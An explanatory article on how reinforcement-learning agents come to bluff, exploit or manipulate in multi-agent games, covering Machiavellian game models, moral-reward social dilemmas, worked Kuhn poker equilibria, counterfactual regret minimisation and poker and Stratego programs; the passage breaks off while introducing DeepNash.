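# Modelling deceptive and self-serving play in multi-agent reinforcement learning

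## Learning agents, games and what counts as deception

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward. In many of these environments, an agent earns more when the others misjudge its cards, role or next move. Researchers have trained agents that bluff at cards, pose as loyal members of a team they are working against, push slower learners into bad habits and drop allies who are no longer useful. Some researchers intended to produce this behaviour, while others found it in agents they had trained to win.

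### One learner, then several

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about the state of its environment and chooses actions that influence that state. This information, called an observation, may cover the whole state or a small part of it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and its only goal is to make the sum of these rewards large. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It starts with a random policy, plays many games and shifts toward the actions that led to higher rewards.

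Rewards often come late, so the agent also needs a forecast. The value of a state s is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over chance and the policy's own randomness, r₁ is the next reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can rob an ally now for a reward of 5, or stay loyal and collect 10 on the third step. The sum includes only the agent's own rewards, not the harm to the ally. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent does better to stay loyal. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 2.5, and robbing is better.

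Many agents learn by an actor-critic method, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates values. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the method calculates an advantage after each step by adding the reward to the discounted value of the new state and subtracting the critic's estimate of the old state's value. Training then makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

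An agent learning alone usually faces an environment whose rules don't change. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, and each keeps changing. As Murphy shows, the probability that an agent's action leads to a particular next state depends on the other agents' policies, so it changes as they learn, even though the rules of the game are fixed. A bluff that wins the pot every time against players who fold will lose money once they have learned to call. The simplest training methods ignore this problem and treat the other players as noise. Other methods give the agent an explicit model of the other players, and a rival can then feed that model misleading evidence.

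### The games they play

In a zero-sum game the players' rewards add up to zero, so in a two-player game such as chess or heads-up poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, groups zero-sum games with fully cooperative ones as "pure-motive" and contrasts them with mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Players in mixed-motive games can form coalitions, and therefore can betray them. Albrecht and colleagues use a mixed-motive foraging task in which robots collect apples. Some apples need two or more robots working together, and only the robots that help collect an apple are rewarded for it. Each robot therefore gains from having partners at the difficult apples and from reaching the easy ones first.

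Games also differ in what the players can see. Both sides in chess see the full position. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists poker, the video game StarCraft and the negotiation game Diplomacy as partially observed. Kuhn poker, a toy game that Murphy works through, has a deck of one Jack, one Queen and one King. Each player gets one card and the third stays face down. A player with the Queen has only the opponent's betting as evidence of whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King, and this uncertainty makes bluffing possible.

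An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most reward against a given set of policies for the other agents. It may do badly against any other set.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In Murphy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect at equilibrium and get −3 each, although mutual cooperation would give them −1 each.

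A Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy first, and the other player (the follower) sees the commitment and plays its best response. The leader predicts that response for every possible commitment and picks the one that gives the leader the highest payoff.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. In a symmetric game like chess, one policy can play both sides, with the board flipped for the second player. The agent then encounters only its own habits of play, and Chelărescu warns that the resulting policies can be idiosyncratic and fail with unfamiliar partners.

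### Updating a belief about a hidden role

An agent that does not know what type of player it is facing can keep a probability for each possibility and revise it with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Take a game with five players, one of them secretly a saboteur. Vera is loyal and knows it, so she gives each of the other four a 25 percent chance of being the saboteur. The table votes on whether to inspect the engine room. From past games Vera reckons that a saboteur votes against inspection 60 percent of the time and a loyal player 20 percent. Cora votes against. Looking at that vote alone, Vera calculates:

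P(saboteur | vote against) = (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

Her suspicion of Cora has doubled. A second vote against, if Vera treats it as independent evidence, takes it to 75 percent.

Now suppose that Cora is the saboteur but has learned to vote for the inspection. By Vera's figures, a saboteur votes that way 40 percent of the time and a loyal player 80 percent, so her suspicion of Cora drops from 25 percent to 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14 percent. Vera's arithmetic is correct, but her figures describe how saboteurs used to vote, and Cora benefits from that. If Vera knew that saboteurs now vote exactly as loyal players do, the vote would carry no information and her suspicion would stay at 25 percent.

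### One sale, six kinds of conduct

In ordinary language, "deception" can refer to several different things, and a bargaining example helps distinguish them. Ada is selling Ben a van whose gearbox slips. She would accept £4,000 and he would pay up to £6,000, but neither knows the other's limit.

Ada conceals the gearbox fault by keeping quiet about it. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion, such as that the van is sound. If Ben suspends judgement and sends for a mechanic, Ada has concealed the fault without deceiving him.

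Ben offers £4,500. Ada would accept, but she picks up the keys and walks towards the door. This is a bluff because she acts as though her position were stronger than it is and risks Ben letting her go.

Ada tells Ben that a dealer has already offered £5,500. No dealer has, so this is a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying therefore doesn't require success, so if Ben does not believe Ada, she has lied without deceiving him. She could also deceive him without lying. "It passed its inspection in March" may be true and still mislead him if the gearbox began to slip in April.

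Haggling is a hard case even for these definitions. Some philosophers think a negotiator lies when he untruthfully says "That is the highest I can go", because he asserts something he does not believe. Others disagree, because negotiators do not vouch for such remarks or expect to be believed.

The other three kinds of conduct do not require a false belief. Ada knows that Ben decides badly in a hurry, so she arranges the viewing for an hour before his ferry leaves. She tells him the truth about everything but still steers his choice to her advantage, which is manipulation. She also knows from earlier sales that Ben always settles halfway between the two opening prices. He opens at £4,000, so she asks for £8,000 instead of £6,000, and he settles at £6,000 instead of £5,000. This is exploitation, because she profits from a regular weakness in how he plays.

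Suppose instead that they agree on £5,000 and Ada promises to hold the van until Friday. Ben turns down another van because of her promise. On Thursday a stranger offers Ada £5,500 and she sells it to him. She has betrayed Ben either way, but she deceived him only if she didn't mean the promise when she made it.

Most of these distinctions apply to learning agents, including those that can make moves but have no language. Deception does not require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who packs a bag, as if for a holiday, to catch a thief. Intention is harder to apply, because asking a trained network what it meant by a bet cannot establish its intention. Researchers have therefore had to devise formal tests as a substitute.

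### Two meanings of "Machiavellian"

Writers on deceptive agents often call them Machiavellian, after Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance author of advice to princes. The word has two separate histories in science.

In psychology, Machiavellianism is a personality trait. After the Second World War, the psychologist Richard Christie wanted to study people who manipulate others, such as the leaders of extremist movements. He found plenty of research on the followers, but the writing on the leaders was psychiatric. He supposed that an effective manipulator would be emotionally detached, unconcerned with conventional morality, free of serious mental illness and not much attached to any ideology. He then wrote questionnaire items in Machiavelli's style to find such people. In 1970 he and Florence Geis named the trait and published their results, including experimental games in which high scorers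 manipulated others more.

Primatologists use the word "Machiavellian" for the hypothesis that intelligence evolved to deal with social problems. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) recounts that until the 1980s most researchers assumed it had evolved to deal with physical problems, such as finding food and remembering safe places. A few dissenters pointed to the difficulty of living in a group, and in 1988 Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the case for this view in *Machiavellian Intelligence*. In one of their examples, a young monkey sees an adult monopolising good food and screams. Its high-ranking mother rushes over and drives the adult off, and the youngster gets the food.

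The hypothesis covers grooming, alliances and making up after fights as much as trickery, and Byrne complains that people confuse it with the personality trait. The evidence for it is mixed. He and Nadia Corp found that neocortex size predicts how often a primate species deceives, according to the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004). But Byrne concedes that great apes, unlike most monkeys, show some ability to represent other minds, even though they don't live in larger groups than monkeys do. Social complexity, at least as measured by group size, therefore cannot be the full explanation.

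He also argues that most recorded deception in animals needs no insight into another mind and can be learned in a way that closely resembles reinforcement learning. An animal with a good memory and a lot of social knowledge can learn the trick from a coincidence. For example, a youngster that once screamed in earnest and ended up with the food can scream again to get more.

### Why researchers build such agents

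Some researchers model people by turning a theory of how manipulative people think into a program and checking whether it behaves as such people do.

Other researchers want to build agents that win games. Programs had to handle hidden cards to beat professionals at poker. Libratus beat them in the two-player game, and Pluribus did so in the six-player game. Diplomacy also requires negotiation, and Cicero reached human-level play while explicitly estimating the other players' intentions.

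A third motive is to study risk. Chelărescu considers agents that can give rewards to one another, an ability researchers introduced to encourage cooperation. In a thought experiment about a game of shared orchards, he points out that one agent could use such gifts to keep the others from exploring and have most of the apples to itself. He also cites a measured result from StarCraft II, where manipulating the observations of one member of a cooperative team cut the team's win rate from 98.9 percent to zero. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) shows that a deceiver can permanently bias what its victim learns by tying its own moves to the victim's exploratory ones, without tampering with what the victim measures. It also outlines defences that remove the bias.

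These agents differ most in whether the designer builds in deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) reserves the term "deceptive reinforcement learning" for training that gives the agent a deceptive objective, and separates it from deception that emerges with no explicit incentive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that deception emerges without being designed in when agents optimise under partial observation and social reward. This conclusion needs some qualification, because someone still chose the game, and its rules may reward deception, as the rules of poker reward bluffing.

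The designer may start from a model of a Machiavellian personality, or add an intrinsic reward for misleading the other players on top of the game's own reward. Some agents get no such bonus but plan using a model of what the others believe or how they learn. The rest get only the game's own reward, so if they come to deceive, it is because deceiving earned them more reward in that game.

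## A game model built from the Machiavellian personality

One way to build a manipulative agent is to take a psychological account of manipulative people and implement each part of it in a program. Julio Clempner, a researcher at the Instituto Politécnico Nacional in Mexico City, has taken this approach. An early version, *Toward Representing Social Interaction* by Clempner, Medel and Cârsteanu, divided Machiavellianism into views, tactics and immorality and represented each with a mathematical function. In 2017 Clempner kept the three parts but remodelled them as a game between leaders and followers and added reinforcement learning.

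Christie and Geis divided the Machiavellian personality into views, tactics and immorality. Views are the belief that the world consists of manipulators and the people they manipulate. Tactics are the methods a person uses to gain power over others, and immorality is a willingness to set aside conventional morality.

### Turning the trait into a game

In the 2017 model, views determine the players' roles. Manipulators act as Stackelberg leaders, who anticipate how the others will respond, and manipulated players act as followers. The designer assigns these roles, so no player learns to become a manipulator. Leaders compete with one another, and so do followers. Tactics are the strategies the players have when the game is solved.

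Each player moves among a small number of states, and its action affects which state comes next. Players try to keep their long-run average cost low, which is the same as keeping reward high. A player's cost depends on everyone's states and actions. To solve the game, the algorithm works with one quantity for each state i and action k:

c(i,k) = d(k|i) × P(i)

Here d(k|i) is the probability that the player chooses action k in state i, and P(i) is the long-run share of time it spends in that state. If a player spends 40 percent of its time in a state and chooses the first action there three times out of four, then c = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for that state and action. The algorithm finds the best values of c, then divides them by P(i) to recover the strategy.

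The next step is to find an equilibrium within each group. For every leader, the algorithm compares its current cost with the lowest cost it could reach by changing only its own strategy, and adds up the differences:

G = Σ [lowest reachable cost − current cost]

A leader whose cost is 50 but could be 42 contributes −8. The sum is never positive, and it reaches zero only when no leader can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A matching sum covers the followers. The algorithm combines both conditions in one function and adds a small penalty term that guarantees a unique solution. To approach that solution, it repeatedly makes a trial move to predict where every player is heading, returns to where the trial began, and makes the real move using the prediction.

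These equations do not fully match the verbal description. The algorithm holds the followers' strategies fixed when it checks whether a leader could do better, whereas a leader that anticipates the followers would compare its options after they had responded to each one. Taken literally, a solution in which both sums are zero is an ordinary Nash equilibrium among all the players, and the leaders no longer have an advantage from moving first.

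### Where the morality comes in

Immorality is the job of the learning part, which Clempner describes as an actor-critic method. The actor is the game solver. It picks each player's action from the current solution, and the player moves to a new state. The critic observes the result and updates two estimates. The first is the probability that action k in state i leads to state j:

π̂(i,j|k) = (times k in i led to j) / (times the player chose k in i)

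If a player has chosen an action 400 times in some state and landed in state 2 on 100 of them, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.25. The estimated cost of the transition is the average of the observed costs, each of which is the true cost plus random noise. The critic then measures the mean squared difference between the new transition estimates and the previous ones, and accepts an update only if this error is shrinking. The actor solves the game again with the improved estimates.

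Clempner describes this as learning from prediction errors, as in other actor-critic methods, but he also interprets it morally. His players mostly follow deontological morality, which judges acts by rules, but can switch to utilitarian morality, which judges acts by their consequences. He treats the switch as immoral. This is odd because utilitarians count everyone's welfare, and in experiments described below, an agent with a utilitarian reward is among the easiest to exploit.

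A more serious problem is that the learning formulas contain no moral quantity. They estimate how the environment behaves and the cost of transitions, and a program that learned taxi routes and fares could use the same two averages. A player could learn from prediction errors that lying is advantageous only if some action in the game were a lie and had a cost, and the model specifies no such action.

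The numerical example has two manipulators and two manipulated players, each with four states and two actions. The players first explore at random, favouring actions that look better, and their estimates settle after about 10,000 iterations. They then follow the game solver, and the process converges after another 1,000 or so, with errors of around one in a million. The first manipulator ends up choosing its first action with probabilities of 54, 80, 21 and 29 percent in the four states, and the first manipulated player with probabilities of 28, 52, 28 and 28 percent. Clempner calls the full set of strategies the manipulation equilibrium.

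It is hard to see any manipulative behaviour in these figures. The states and actions have no assigned meaning. The estimated transition probabilities all lie between 0.19 and 0.31, close to the 0.25 that four equally likely states would give, so a player's action hardly affects its next state. Clempner also does not compare the leaders' costs with their costs in a game without leaders. The example shows that the algorithm converges, and he left tests on real situations to future work.

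### What a leader gains by committing

A much smaller game shows the leader's advantage. The leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, because its payoff is one higher from U than from D whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays L. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

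If the leader commits to D and the follower can see the commitment, the follower's best response is R, which gives it 2 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. The commitment has to be binding because once the follower has chosen R, the leader would prefer to switch to U and get 4.

The leader can do better still by committing to a probability. Suppose it will play U with probability p, and the follower knows p but not how the draw will come out. The follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so it is willing to play R as long as p is no more than 2/3. When the follower plays R, the leader expects:

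4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

The leader therefore raises p to 2/3 and expects about 3.67. At that point the follower is indifferent, and if it chose L the leader would get only 1.67. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption matters little here, because with p = 0.66 the follower strictly prefers R and the leader still gets 3.66.

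Clempner's scheme would classify this leader as a manipulator, even though the follower knows the leader's strategy, believes nothing false and responds as well as it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers often describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and then asks whether all such influence should count. The leader has openly changed what the follower's options are worth, as a shop does when it posts a price. Ada's ferry trick in the previous section was different because it relied on Ben deciding badly in a hurry.

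The follower's payoff also does not settle whether the leader is manipulating it. The follower gets 2 when the leader commits to D, which is more than it gets at the Nash equilibrium, but only 0.67 when the leader commits to the mixture. The mixture hurts the follower, but a monopolist's price rise hurts buyers too, and few people would call that manipulation. If manipulation means any steering of another's choices to one's own advantage, it includes the leader's behaviour but also that of every shop that sets prices, so "commitment" is the more accurate word for what the leader does.

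The leader could deceive the follower if it were able to announce the mixture and secretly play U every time. The follower would still choose R, and the leader would get 4 while the follower got nothing. The Stackelberg model excludes this by assuming that the leader must keep its commitment.

A follower can deceive too, if the leader doesn't know its payoffs and has to learn them. If the follower answers L whenever the leader gives U any chance, and R only when the leader commits fully to D, the leader learns that D is its best commitment, and the follower gets 2 instead of 0.67. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, studied this problem in security games, where a defender learns what to commit to by observing an attacker's responses. They found that an untruthful attacker normally drives the defender to a maximin strategy, the one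 with the best worst-case payoff, which makes the learning pointless. The manipulated player here is the leader, not the follower as in Clempner's arrangement, and it actually holds a false belief.

### Clempner's later games

Clempner has since applied the scheme to bargaining and security. *Manipulation power in bargaining games using machiavellianism* (Clempner and Trejo, 2021) places a Nash bargaining problem inside the leader-follower game. In Nash bargaining, the players choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement, and weights can favour one side. Here each player's weight depends on whether it is a manipulator or manipulated, and the manipulated players always break ties in the manipulators' favour. The designer again assigns the manipulators' power.

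Clempner's *Learning machiavellian strategies for manipulation in Stackelberg security games* (2022) makes the defenders the manipulators and the attackers the manipulated. Reinforcement learning again represents immorality. The paper's example is a patrol schedule for a smart city. But researchers already modelled security as a game in which a defender commits first, as in the work by Gan and colleagues, without giving the defender a personality trait.

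Another of his games, in *A Manipulation Game Based on Machiavellian Strategies* (2022), is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. The manipulators partly control what the manipulated players know, and the method looks for the arrangement that makes those players most likely to accept a proposal. The example is about playing on emotions in a negotiation.

*Manipulation Game Considering No-Regret Strategies* (Clempner, 2025) describes a game that also involves false beliefs. Each player has a private type and sends a public message about it, which may be false. The game has three levels. Manipulators move first, the manipulated players respond, and manipulators at the lowest level adjust to that response. In the paper's example, a lobbying group for oil companies sponsors reports that exaggerate demand for oil. Regulators then subsidise production and relax environmental penalties,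 and oil producers expand output to profit from the subsidies.

The mathematics does not support this story very well. Clempner assumes that all players know the true transition probabilities, which the lobby is supposed to misrepresent. The transition figures printed for the example are not probabilities as they stand, since the first row adds up to about 2.36 instead of 1. The costs are random numbers. The solver settles on a policy, but nothing in the inputs describes oil, lobbying or regulation, so we cannot learn from the result whether exaggerated reports would work on a regulator.

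### Writing a character into the reward

A simpler way to give an agent a character is to change its reward and leave the rest of the learning method alone. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides (2021), in *Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents*, did this with the dictator game, in which one player divides some tokens and the other has no say. In their modified version, a token can be worth more to one player than to the other. They trained three agents on 11 such choices using proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

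The selfish agent's reward was the fraction of tokens it kept. The "Leontief" agent got the most reward when both players ended up with equal payoffs. The "perfect substitutes" agent got the most reward by giving everything away when tokens were worth more to the other player, and keeping everything when they were worth more to itself. Suppose there are 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to the agent if kept and 3 points to the other player if given away. The selfish agent keeps them all and gets 40 points, while the other player gets none. The Leontief agent keeps 30 and gives away 10, so both players get 30 points. The perfect-substitutes agent gives away all 40, so the other player gets 120 points.

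All three agents learned to behave as intended. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides then put them into a video game, where each agent shared shield energy with a human partner, and asked 30 students to rate the agents' believability on a five-point scale. The selfish agent scored 3.84, the perfect-substitutes agent 4.19 and the Leontief agent 4.5. The selfish agent scored lowest even though selfish behaviour was the most common in the earlier human experiment that inspired the three profiles. The video game was cooperative, and players might judge a selfish rival differently from a selfish partner. The dictator game is also a limited model of deceptive play because the other player has no choice to manipulate, and selfishness amounts to keeping the tokens.

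The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other player a move. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired agents with different moral rewards for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 2 each. If only one defected, it got 4 and its partner got 1. Each agent saw what both had done in the previous round and learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run reward expected from each action a in each situation s:

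Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The term in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α was 0.01. The agent's moral character is defined entirely by r. A deontological agent, for example, gets −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If all its estimates are still zero, one such defection lowers its estimate for defecting to −0.05, and repeated penalties lower it further. Clempner describes this kind of error-driven moral learning in words, and here the errors update estimates of a moral quantity.

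| Character | Reward in each round | Outcome against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | It cooperates and the selfish agent defects |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who just cooperated, otherwise 0 | It cooperates and the selfish agent defects |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | It cooperates and the selfish agent defects |
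| Equality | 1 − (difference between payoffs / their sum) | Both defect |

These outcomes occurred in all 100 runs. The utilitarian agent tolerates exploitation because cooperating with a defector produces a total of 5 points (1 for itself and 4 for its partner), while defecting produces only 4. The equality agent defends itself by defecting, since it earns a reward of 1 when both defect but only 0.4 when it cooperates with a defector. It also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 percent of runs, although this faded with longer training.

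The selfish agent's behavior depended heavily on the game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, two selfish agents ended up cooperating in 21 percent of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, a selfish agent and most of the moral agents cooperated with each other in more than 55 percent of runs. The selfish reward was the same in all three games, so it cannot alone explain the agent's ruthlessness in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

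*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) added four antisocial agents by reversing the moral rewards. The anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimize the total payoff, and the inequality agent prefers unequal payoffs. The aggressive agent gets a reward of 5 for any defection. The "malicious deontological" agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, which makes it the closest of the four to a traitor. Populations of 16 agents, half of them of one type, chose their own partners over 30,000 episodes, seeing only each candidate's last move.

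About 70 percent of players cooperated by the end in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, compared with about 60 percent in those with a deontological majority. The figure was lower because deontological agents learned to choose partners who had just defected, which their designers did not intend. Their reward punishes them only for defecting against a cooperator, so a recent defector is the safest partner. They sought out aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents and cooperated with them, but those partners defected in return, and the deontological agents earned less from the game than any other type. Malicious agents looked for victims, so they avoided selfish partners, who would probably defect, and preferred deontological and kind ones.

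The malicious agents choose vulnerable partners and take advantage of them, which an observer might call Machiavellian, but Tennant and colleagues rewarded them directly for doing so. These agents also don't need to mislead anyone, because they can pick partners who cooperate even with known defectors. A selfish agent has a better reason to pretend, since a record of cooperation could attract partners whom it could then exploit. In most populations, though, selfish agents cooperated only slightly more often than their random exploration would explain. Tennant and colleagues attribute this small excess to pressure to get selected.

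## Bluffing and feigned interest learned from reward alone

Tennant and colleagues produced treacherous agents by rewarding treachery. Poker programs bluff even though their only reward is the chips they win or lose. Kuhn poker is small enough that we can work out why by hand.

### Kuhn poker worked in full

Each player puts in an ante of 1 and is dealt the Jack, the Queen or the King. The first player checks or bets 1. If they bet, the second player can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding 1, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second player can also check, in which case the higher card wins the antes, or bet 1, in which case the first player must fold or call.

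Nobody should call with the Jack, which cannot win, or fold the King, which cannot lose. Betting the Queen gains nothing, because an opponent with the Jack will fold and one with the King will call. The players still have to decide how often to bet the Jack and the King, and how often to call with the Queen.

Suppose the second player has the Queen and faces a bet. The pot holds two antes and the bet, so the caller risks 1 to win 3. If q is the probability that the bettor has the Jack, calling beats folding by an average of:

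3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

This is zero when q = 1/4. If fewer than one bet in four is a bluff, the second player should fold every Queen, and the first player's King never wins more than the ante. If more than one in four is a bluff, the second player should call every time, and the bluffs lose money. The first player is equally likely to have the Jack or the King, so to make one bet in four a bluff, they bet the Jack with probability a and the King with probability 3a. Since 3a cannot exceed 1, a is at most 1/3.

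The second player's calls need a similar balance. A first player who checks the Jack always loses 1. One who bets it loses 2 against the King. Against a Queen that calls with probability c, the bettor expects −2c + (1 − c) = 1 − 3c. The average of −2 and 1 − 3c is −1 when c = 1/3, so at that frequency bluffing and checking are equally good. The same reasoning gives the other frequencies:

| Card | First player's opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
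|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability a | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 | Folds |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability a + 1/3 | Checks | Calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bets with probability 3a | Calls | Bets | Calls |

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that these are the only optimal strategies. The value of the game is easiest to verify at a = 0, where the first player always checks. With the first player's card named first, that player's average results are −1 for Jack against Queen, −1 for Jack against King, 2/3 for Queen against Jack, −4/3 for Queen against King, 4/3 for King against Jack and 1 for King against Queen. These add up to −1/3, so the average over the six equally likely deals is −1/18. Every other permitted value of a gives the same average.

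The first player can therefore play optimally without ever bluffing, but only if they also never open with a bet on the King, a habit Kuhn calls underbidding. A first player who always bets the King and never the Jack loses at least 1/9 per hand to an opponent who responds as well as possible, twice the equilibrium loss. The second player has only one optimal strategy, and it includes bluffing with the Jack a third of the time.

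How much the players bluff depends on the stakes. If the bet is half the ante, the first player always bets the King and bluffs with one Jack in five. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, neither player bluffs at all. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a more general rule for a player who appears to have a probability P of holding the better hand. If the pot holds K units, that player should bluff one unit with probability:

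[1 / (1 + K)] × [P / (1 − P)]

For a Kuhn pot of 2 and P = 1/2, this is 1/3, which is also how often the first player bluffs when they always bet the King.

### How counterfactual regret minimisation finds the frequencies

Kuhn found his solution by ruling out bad strategies by hand. In larger games, programs can find bluffing frequencies by playing against themselves and tracking regret, the difference between what another action would have earned and what the player earned.

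*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates regret matching with rock-paper-scissors. You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose 1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so your regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round you choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so you play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If you play scissors and lose to rock, your regret rises by 1 for rock and by 2 for paper. The totals are then 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so your next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

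In a card game, a player makes several decisions and cannot see everything that matters to them. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, therefore keep separate regrets for each information set, meaning a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. "I have the Queen and my opponent has bet" is one information set, whichever card the opponent has. The algorithm works as follows:

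1. Start with equal probabilities for the actions at every information set.
2. For each action, calculate the expected payoff from taking it there and following the current strategy afterwards. Subtract the expected payoff of the current strategy.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that point if the player were trying to get there. This weighting is what makes the regret "counterfactual".
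4. Add the result to the running total for that action. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals, or with equal probabilities if no total is positive.
5. Repeat many times, and use the average of all the strategies along the way.

In the first round both players act at random. When the first player opens with the Jack, a bet earns −0.5 on average, because the opponent folds half the time. A check earns −1.25, because the player sometimes goes on to call with a card that cannot win. The even mixture of the two is worth −0.875, so the regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. As a result, the first player bets every Jack in the second round.

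Meanwhile, the second player has learned to call with every Queen and King. The bluff now earns −2, while a check would earn −1, which adds 1 to the regret for checking. The total regrets are 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, so in the third round the first player bets 37.5 percent of Jacks. (The weight in step 3 is the same for both actions, so it cancels out.) The bluffing frequency has gone from 50 percent to 100 and then to 37.5, and it keeps swinging as each player reacts to the other, but its average settles down.

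Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the average strategies produced by counterfactual regret minimization approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at each information set, so reducing those regrets lowers the bound on overall regret. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. The bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The procedure does not refer to bluffing or to the opponent's beliefs.

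### Poker programs, then and now

Zinkevich and colleagues applied the algorithm to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has just under 10¹⁸ game states. They grouped similar hands to reduce this to about 1.65 trillion states, then ran the algorithm for 2 billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. In this simplified game, a perfect opponent could win at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. The test does not cover opponents who exploit differences between hands that were grouped together.

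In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta came very close to solving the full game of limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, ran a faster version of the algorithm on 4,800 processors for 68 days. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per game from it. Libratus won its 2017 match at no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it made aggressive "overbets", which were not part of top-level play at the time.

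Researchers now also want programs to win more from weak players. An equilibrium strategy for a two-player game does not lose on average if the players take turns acting first, but it plays the same way against every opponent, even one who folds too often. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave an actor-critic agent a record of all the earlier hands against its current opponent. They trained it against strong and weak versions of itself and against hand-written players with faults such as playing too aggressively or too cautiously.

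In Leduc hold'em, a small research game, the agent won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the flawed players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only against past versions of itself. In Kuhn poker the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, the agent's winnings fell by about half, so much of its advantage came from observing the opponent's habits. The agent was exploiting those habits, as Ada does when she asks for £8,000 because Ben always splits the difference. The experiment covered only two small games and opponents that never adapt. Murgoci and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, language models still struggled to match specialised poker agents, especially against equilibrium play.

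### DeepNash and the Stratego bluffs

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece's square, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. The ranks run down from the Marshal (10) to the Scout (2), but the even weaker Spy captures the Marshal if the Spy attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

Basic counterfactual regret minimisation stores a total for every action at every information set, which is impossible in Stratego, a game with around 10⁵³⁵ states. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeepNash, an agent that learns a policy in a neural network instead. DeepNash does not search ahead or separately model what the opponent's pieces might be.

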